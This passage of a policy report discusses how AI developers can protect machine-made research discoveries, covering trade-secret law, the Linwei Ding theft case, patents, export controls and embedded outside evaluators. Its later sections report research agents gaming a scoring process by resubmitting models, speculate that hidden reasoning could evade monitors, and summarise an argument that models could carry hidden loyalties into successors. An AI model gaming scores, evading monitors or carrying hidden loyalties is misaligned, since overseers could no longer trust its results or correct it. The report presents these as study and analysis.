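How much of a discovery ends up in the weights will vary. A model is more likely to learn a method that appears in hundreds of experiment logs than one that appears once among billions of words. The company could test whether a model has learned a method by giving the problem to two versions, one trained on the research records and one not, without letting either read those records. If only the first came up with the method, it had probably learned it from the records. If it failed in a few attempts, it may still have learned the method.

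One alternative is to leave the research in the shared memory and let the model search it. The company can then control each search and delete old notes. Another is to train a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, for each compartment and load it only for agents that work there. Someone who stole the main weights would not get the discoveries in the adapters. However, both approaches keep the compartments separate, so results again become difficult to combine. A model trained on everything would probably be best at finding combinations.

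It would also be the most valuable model to steal. In the earlier illustration, a thief who began 2.5 times behind and stole only the leader's weights was 5 times behind a year later. If those weights had also contained all the leader's discoveries in a form the thief could use, the thief would have been only 2 times behind.

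## How the law treats stolen machine-made discoveries

If someone steals a developer's discoveries, a court can jail the thief, award damages or order a competitor to stop using them. The law deters some thefts and punishes others, but it rarely restores a secret, because a court cannot make the competitor's engineers forget what they have read. In the United States, developers rely mainly on trade-secret law, which protects private information without registration. Patents and government secrecy powers cover much less of what automated researchers produce.

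### What makes a result a trade secret

US federal law sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or easy for competitors to find out lawfully. It must have actual or potential economic value because it is secret. Its owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

None of these conditions concerns who or what made the discovery. A training method that an AI agent found overnight can be a trade secret of the agent's developer on the same terms as one that took a researcher a year. Failed experiments can qualify too. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, includes the example of long and expensive research that proves a process will not work.

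However, automation could weaken some claims. The law allows a rival to find the same method independently or work it out from a product it has bought. If agents at any well-equipped laboratory could find a method in an afternoon, a defendant could argue that it was too easy to discover to count as a secret. That argument would be weaker for results that took expensive, large-scale tests.

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI data centres, gives a public example of reasonable measures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google guarded its buildings, required two-factor authentication, logged file transfers and limited access to the files to employees whose jobs involved them. Its security team received an alert if an employee's account and door badge were used in different places.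 Every employee also signed a promise to keep the company's secrets.

Ding still copied files for about a year before anyone noticed. The Straits Times reports in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* that his lawyers argued the documents did not legally qualify as trade secrets, but the jury convicted him and the judge let the theft convictions stand. So security measures don't have to work every time. Most of Google's would fit RAND's ISL2 or ISL3, which suggests that a company can win in court without the soundproofed rooms of ISL4.

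A developer could fail to meet the legal standard for protecting its research notes if it guarded its weights closely but left the notes on a drive that every employee and agent could open. A court would look at how the company protected the information in dispute, so strong security around the weights would probably not help much.

The volume of automated research also makes secrets harder to prove. The owner has to identify the secret in court, and in Ding's case prosecutors sorted the stolen material into seven categories. A developer whose agents produce 10,000 results a day may struggle to show that it treated a particular result as secret if nobody had ever reviewed it. Even crude labels would help if the system attached them when a job starts.

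Publication ends the protection, sometimes even when it was unintended. When OpenAI's agent posted PowerCool to a public contest, the participants who read it there had done nothing improper, so OpenAI would have had little basis for stopping them from using it.

The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets sets much the same conditions and also allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. Chinese law differs more in how a company proves theft. Since 2019, an owner can shift the burden of proof to the defendant by producing initial evidence that it protected the information and that someone took it. This could help a developer that suspects a rival of using its method but can't inspect the rival's training runs.

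### Why patents fit badly

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, even if they found it independently. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. If software efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, it will grow almost fivefold in that time, so a short-lived discovery might be out of date before rivals could read about it. But the patent would then be worth little, because nobody would still be using the method.

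A patent on a training method is hard to enforce because competitors train their models on private servers. A US patent also generally doesn't stop a company from using the method in China.

The patent must also name a human inventor. In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), a US appeals court rejected an application that named an AI system as the sole inventor. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) tells examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor or joint inventor. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of "conception", which requires a person to have had a definite idea of the complete, working invention, not just a general goal or research plan.

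This guidance replaced a version from February 2024 and, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026), still applied in late November 2026. The law firm advises businesses not to assume they have an inventor if someone gives an AI tool a broad objective and adopts its answer. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tile sizes could raise this problem. Google's engineers set the task, but the system found the rule, so it is unclear whether any person conceived it in the legal sense.

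Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026) notes that Thaler left open who counts as the inventor when a person uses AI to help develop an invention. The patent office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so a developer might well obtain a patent on a machine-made method. A competitor could then challenge the patent by asking for records of who did what, and an automated laboratory's logs might show that the AI agent had the idea.

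### The Linwei Ding case

The jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets about Google's custom AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a specialised network card, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He took neither weights nor a training recipe, but what he stole was, like an algorithmic discovery, know-how that could help someone build AI systems for years.

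He pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. They came to 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. At about 3 kilobytes a page, that much plain text would take up 42 megabytes, roughly one fifty-thousandth the size of the weights in Dean's comparison.

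Google did not notice Ding's uploads until December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had destroyed his copies, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. Google found them in its records three weeks later, after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of a start-up called Zhisuan.

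Even then, establishing what was missing took time. Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft involving more than 500 files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Eleven months later, a new indictment alleged 14 counts involving more than 1,000 files.

The table shows what would have happened if Ding had stolen a training method on the first day and the field's software efficiency had kept doubling every eight months:

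| Event | Months after the first upload | Growth in software efficiency since then |
|---|---|---|
| First upload, May 2022 | 0 | None |
| Google finds the early uploads, December 2023 | 19 | 5-fold |
| First indictment, March 2024 | 21 | 6-fold |
| Verdict, January 2026 | 44 | 45-fold |
| Sentence, September 2026 | 51 | 83-fold |

A thief could have used the method for most of its useful life before the company learned of the theft. By the time the thief was sentenced, the method would probably have been obsolete.

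The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had shown that Ding sought to work with Chinese state bodies in autumn 2023, but the judge did not accept this as proof of what he intended when he uploaded the files months earlier.

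Ding's theft convictions did not depend on a government's involvement. In June the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that he meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought this too low. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). That is about 13 months' pay at the salary another Chinese start-up offered him in 2022.

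Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

A year in prison and the end of a career may well deter an engineer who lives in California, but they would not deter a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the United States, and they do not punish the company that receives the files. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that the material is gone whichever law applies.

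The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) allows the government to sanction foreign people and companies involved in significant theft of American trade secrets, including some recipients. The Trump administration first used it in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*. In October the State Department applied it to the start-up programme MiraclePlus, Zhisuan and three related firms, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions may freeze the firms' American assets and restrict their banking. MiraclePlus denies that it invested in Zhisuan.

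Sanctions could discourage investors from backing a company built on stolen know-how. They matter less to a recipient with no American assets, customers or suppliers.

### What employees may take to a new job

Ding's files left a record, but employees carry many discoveries away in memory, and courts have to separate what a person learned to do from what the employer owns. An engineer can use a general ability to spot an unstable training run in any job, but the exact settings that fixed one at the last company may be a trade secret, even if the engineer memorised them and took no documents.

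In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to get xAI's source code and other secrets. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the complaint in February 2026, mainly because xAI had described what departing employees did without adequately alleging that OpenAI had told them to take anything or had used what they took. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint. Hiring a competitor's staff is legal, and California bars most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

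Trade secret theft is much easier to prove when someone has downloaded files. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer, copied thousands of files from a password-protected server before he left Google's self-driving car project and later joined Uber. Prosecutors said he "took a trade secret on his way out the door", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

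If an AI agent made the discovery, the employer may find it easier to show that the method was not just part of an employee's skill, because the logs record when the method first appeared and who read it. But the employer would still have to prove that the employee's new company was using the method. For a one-page training technique with no visible effect on the product, that could be harder than proving who invented it.

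### Export controls on weights and know-how

Export rules can make some transfers illegal even when nothing is stolen. The US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it.

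The rule did not create a matching control on the methods used to train such models, partly because those methods are harder to define. A regulator can set a threshold for weights because developers can count the operations in a training run, but no similar number identifies an important discovery. In 2018, the department had asked for comments on whether to control areas of AI such as deep learning and reinforcement learning, which are so broad that a control on them would cover much of the field.

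Export controls cover some unpublished know-how, including technical information needed to develop, produce or use items on a control list, such as some advanced chips. Unlisted information generally needs a licence only for certain destinations, recipients or uses, such as an embargoed country or a blacklisted company. Published information is mostly exempt.

The rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export to the employee's country, which may require a licence. This "deemed export" rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents. Ding became one in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the year before he began copying files, so the rule would not have limited what Google could show him.

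An American developer can therefore share discoveries about most training methods with Chinese researchers it employs without an export licence. A control on AI research methods would change that for many laboratories. The EU also controls electronic transfers of listed technology out of its territory, but it has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule.

In 2020 China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, which gave the government a say in any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. A state can therefore control an algorithm by describing what it does, though this is easier for a product feature than for a training method that can improve almost any model.

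### Secrecy orders and "born secret" research

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing the patent application would harm national security. The patent office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may seek compensation. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

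These orders can cover work with no government funding. In 1978 the government imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It lifted the order after protests. A new AI training method could also receive an order if its developer applied for a patent. But a developer that wants to keep the method secret has little reason to apply, and so can avoid the system.

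Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works alone and has never seen a government document. People call such information "born secret". The rule would presumably also cover a new weapon design worked out by an automated researcher, because the rule depends on the subject of the information and not on its author.

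It would not apply to a better way of training language models, even if the resulting model could help with weapons research. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The government could fund the research and classify the results under a contract, but it would need new legislation to impose similar secrecy on a company's independent work.

Such a law could face a constitutional challenge. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the American magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the courts never made a final ruling on whether the born-secret rule is compatible with free speech. An AI version would restrict mathematics and code with many harmless uses, so it would be harder to defend than a rule about bombs.

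It would also have the practical advantage of protecting automated research results before anyone had reviewed them. But Congress would have to define the restricted subject. A narrow definition would miss discoveries that nobody had anticipated, and a broad one could make it illegal for a laboratory's own engineers to read their agents' logs without government clearance.

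## What secrecy costs research, safety work and outside oversight

If engineers could not read their own agents' logs, they could not build on what the agents had found. Under strong secrecy, rivals may also never learn of a method that would make their models safer, outside evaluators may be unable to check what a company says about risk, and fewer people will be able to notice if someone misuses the most capable systems.

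### Slower research

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of compartmentalised research. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required. He later claimed that this made the project more efficient as well as more secure, because people kept to their own work. But the physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months, because people who each held part of an answer could not share what they knew.

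A story told by the physicist Richard Feynman gives a rough idea of how secrecy affected work on the Manhattan Project, though nobody could rerun the project without it to measure the effect. At Los Alamos, a group of young technicians ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine more in three months. But he had also just taken over the group and changed how it worked, so the explanation alone probably did not make them nine times as fast.

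Los Alamos was more open internally than Groves wanted. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed their problems. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. Stricter limits on sharing between groups might have reduced what he learned, though much of it came from his own work.

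Two economic studies found that follow-on work fell when outsiders couldn't freely use a result. Heidi Williams (2013) studied human genes that the company Celera sequenced first and shared only on restrictive terms, and found that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. Daniel Gross (2019) studied about 11,000 inventions that the US government ordered kept secret during the Second World War. The orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, but they also reduced follow-on invention. Both studies are better evidence about withholding results from the world than about restricting access to them within a company.

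An experiment with AI agents is closer to the case of an automated laboratory. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had five agents look for ways to train a model not to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score when they shared results and code on a forum, and 17.1% without the forum. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be luck. In a separate test of the value of a literature review, the complete system scored 29.4%, which differs from its earlier 23.3% by about as much as the scores with and without the forum differ.

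Suppose compartments did slow a leading developer by 27%. In the earlier illustration, the leader's software efficiency grew tenfold in a year, which left it 1.5 times as efficient as a rival that received every discovery two months late. With the slowdown, the leader's efficiency would grow only 5.4-fold. If the compartments stopped the leak completely and the rival improved threefold by itself, the leader would end the year 1.8 times as efficient as the rival. Its lead would be slightly larger, but its software would be little more than half as efficient as it could have been. If compartments slowed the leader by more than about 36%, its lead would be smaller than if it had let everything leak.

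The best reply is that a company can choose where to restrict sharing. Letting agents share results freely inside an isolated environment, like the one suggested earlier for testing combinations of methods, would preserve most of the forum's benefit.

### Safety methods that rivals never see

A method that stops models from deceiving people does the most good if every developer uses it. Chen and colleagues' main experiment shows how quickly automated researchers might produce such methods, at least for problems that researchers already know how to measure. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small, openly available models. They tackled ten failures:

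- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- answering harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- claims that the given source does not support (hallucination)
- social bias
- privacy violations
- exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

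Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It repeated this for up to 48 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. They also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

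The comparison favoured the agents, which could test and revise their methods, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic's chart shows 85% for the agents and 20% for the people, but the second figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed a check on the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

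The experiment covered only failures that have a benchmark and did not test whether the improvements persist after further training. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

Anthropic published the paper along with the code and benchmarks. It had done much the same with earlier automated safety research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) released the code for agents that study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) released an agent that fixes safety failures. So security concerns have not stopped the company from sharing this kind of work.

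But these releases include the automated researcher's working parts as well as its findings. Someone could probably replace the safety tests in Chen and colleagues' system with mathematics or coding tests and use it to look for ways to make models more capable. They would still have to pay for a capable model to run it.

A further experiment shows how a safety finding can also make training more efficient. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for training data to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the finished model. Anthropic says this is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. If that held up for safety in general, a rival could use the method to build a safer model, or to finish safety training sooner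 and use the saved resources to make the model more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback likewise improved both safety and capability.

A rule for releasing safety research would therefore have to weigh the harm a method prevents in other companies' models against the ability it adds to them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A release rule would also need to test whether a method makes models significantly better or cheaper to train.

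The rule would also have to depend on whether publishing a method makes it easier to defeat. A technique for making models more honest may work just as well after publication, but a description of what a monitor looks for could help someone evade the monitor. Withholding a method gains little if rivals would soon find it anyway.

The finding may also be wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. A developer would then believe that its next model was safe when it was not. Outside researchers are more likely to find such an error if they can read the work. But if they also missed it, publication would spread the faulty method to every company that trusted it.

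The strongest reply to this objection is that a company can keep its other research secret and still publish its safety work. This works for a separate study on open models, but it's harder for a method that depends on the company's own training process, because the method would normally take on that process's label. Developers could then share the method privately with one another's safety teams, or publish only what they learned about failures. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports. Each company learned about weaknesses in its own models without seeing how the other trained its models.

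### What outside evaluators can see

Secrecy also makes it harder to check a company's claims about danger. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but ordinary readers could not assess it.

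In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. But in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

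The companies worried that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two laboratories at once. Thieves also target evaluators. METR, which holds confidential information from several developers, had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

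On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a system of three tiers. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators a month later, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research:

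| Arrangement | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Findings without approval; Anthropic may redact, and evaluators may challenge this publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Much the same as the second tier |
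| OpenAI, with Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four agreed questions | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Model architecture, which is excluded, can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. In Chen and colleagues' study, the monitor detected cheating largely because the agents wrote down their plans. A new network design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Monitors would then detect less cheating, and evaluators who could not examine the design might not know why.

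OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company, and METR will at first examine only one large training run. Evaluators do not have access to Slack. Another evaluator, Transluce, cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi is glad the work is happening but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration, so they have reason to be angry, but their complaint about access is consistent with the published terms.

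Giving evaluators security clearance, or a private equivalent, would let them see nearly everything while limiting the risk of leaks. The added risk depends on how many people already know the secret. At the 0.5% rate of compromise per person that Dean assumed, adding six evaluators to a group of 200 employees raises the chance that at least one person is compromised from 63% to 64%. Adding the same six to a compartment of ten people raises it from 5% to 8%. A company could reduce the added risk by letting two evaluators into each of the smallest compartments instead of all six.

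The evaluators could then publish a summary of how fast research is speeding up, or whether a model has crossed a threshold, without saying which methods were responsible. METR did roughly this in November, when it published an assessment of Anthropic that gave a figure for the speed-up even though the company had redacted much of the evidence. OpenAI has since released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. Such figures show the pace of progress but are of little use to anyone trying to copy the methods behind it.

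Readers can trust a summary only as much as they can trust the people who checked it. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Unlike a bank, though, Anthropic chose its own inspector. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter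 from evaluators saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A government agency with a legal right of access would not depend on a company's goodwill. The Decoder reports that Amodei has himself called for mandatory outside testing that would cover automated research, with a government agency able to block dangerous models.

Outside access can also make secrets safer. In March, METR staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and in October a joint team from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Such systems could help stop an agent from leaking a discovery. Both exercises alerted the companies to new vulnerabilities that a thief might otherwise have found first.

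### Fewer people who could notice abuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. People who attempt a coup today need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. AI systems could do much of their work. A few people might have exclusive access to systems far ahead of everyone else's, or someone might secretly train a system to be loyal to them. If that system then did the research for its successor, it could pass on the hidden loyalty.

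Strict compartments would make a hidden loyalty in a model harder to detect. A larger group is more likely to leak, but it is also more likely to include someone who will report abuse. Suppose each person who understands how a model is trained has a 2% chance of noticing a hidden loyalty and reporting it. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one report is 98%. With ten, it is 18%, and it could be lower still because a leader planning to abuse the system could choose all ten.

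Publishing every training method would solve part of this problem, but small teams could then apply the cheap post-training methods to openly available models, and some of those teams might want to build weapons. A company also couldn't take back a method once it was published, whereas it can withdraw an auditor's access.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, and access to powerful capabilities for several independent parties. They also want strong security, because a thief or insider who can tamper with a model could plant a loyalty in it. A company could adopt these measures and still keep a training recipe secret, provided that people who do not answer to its leaders can inspect the recipe.

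### The case for sharing efficiency gains

Supporters of openness regard most efficiency gains as ordinary scientific progress. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, a way of organising a transformer's calculations so that a chip spends less time moving data and produces the same answers faster. Developers across the industry adopted it, as did university researchers who could never have paid for the research. Supporters of openness argue that keeping such a method secret forces everyone else to waste electricity or spend money rediscovering it. If five companies each spent $100 million testing the same fifty ideas, as in the earlier example, $400 million would go on repeated work.

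Critics of secrecy also doubt that it would stop the most dangerous competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that America's adversaries are good at espionage and that most technology companies are poorly prepared for it. He expected that if models were closed, a few large companies and those adversaries would have the leading systems, while universities, start-ups and small businesses would not. He was writing mainly about weights, but the argument applies at least as well to discoveries, which are harder to guard.

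The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that attempts to stop AI from spreading would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies, so that a single failure could do great damage. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, and they want defenders to have good AI too.

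Openness might not close the gap between large and small developers. If a method works best at large scale, the company with the most chips gains the most when someone publishes it. Companies might also spend less on research if competitors could use the results immediately. And anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would see a faster pace for everyone as a drawback.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take "no normative stance" on which discoveries developers should share or secure. They call it "highly contested" whether society is better off when general improvements spread widely, and they expect the answer may change as AI systems develop new beneficial or dangerous abilities. They list factors to consider, including whether a discovery could enable harm, how likely others are to find it independently, and how it affects competition and the overall pace of AI development. Their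 framework leaves the decision to the company that owns the discovery, which has much more reason to consider its own losses from a leak than what others lose because of its secrecy.
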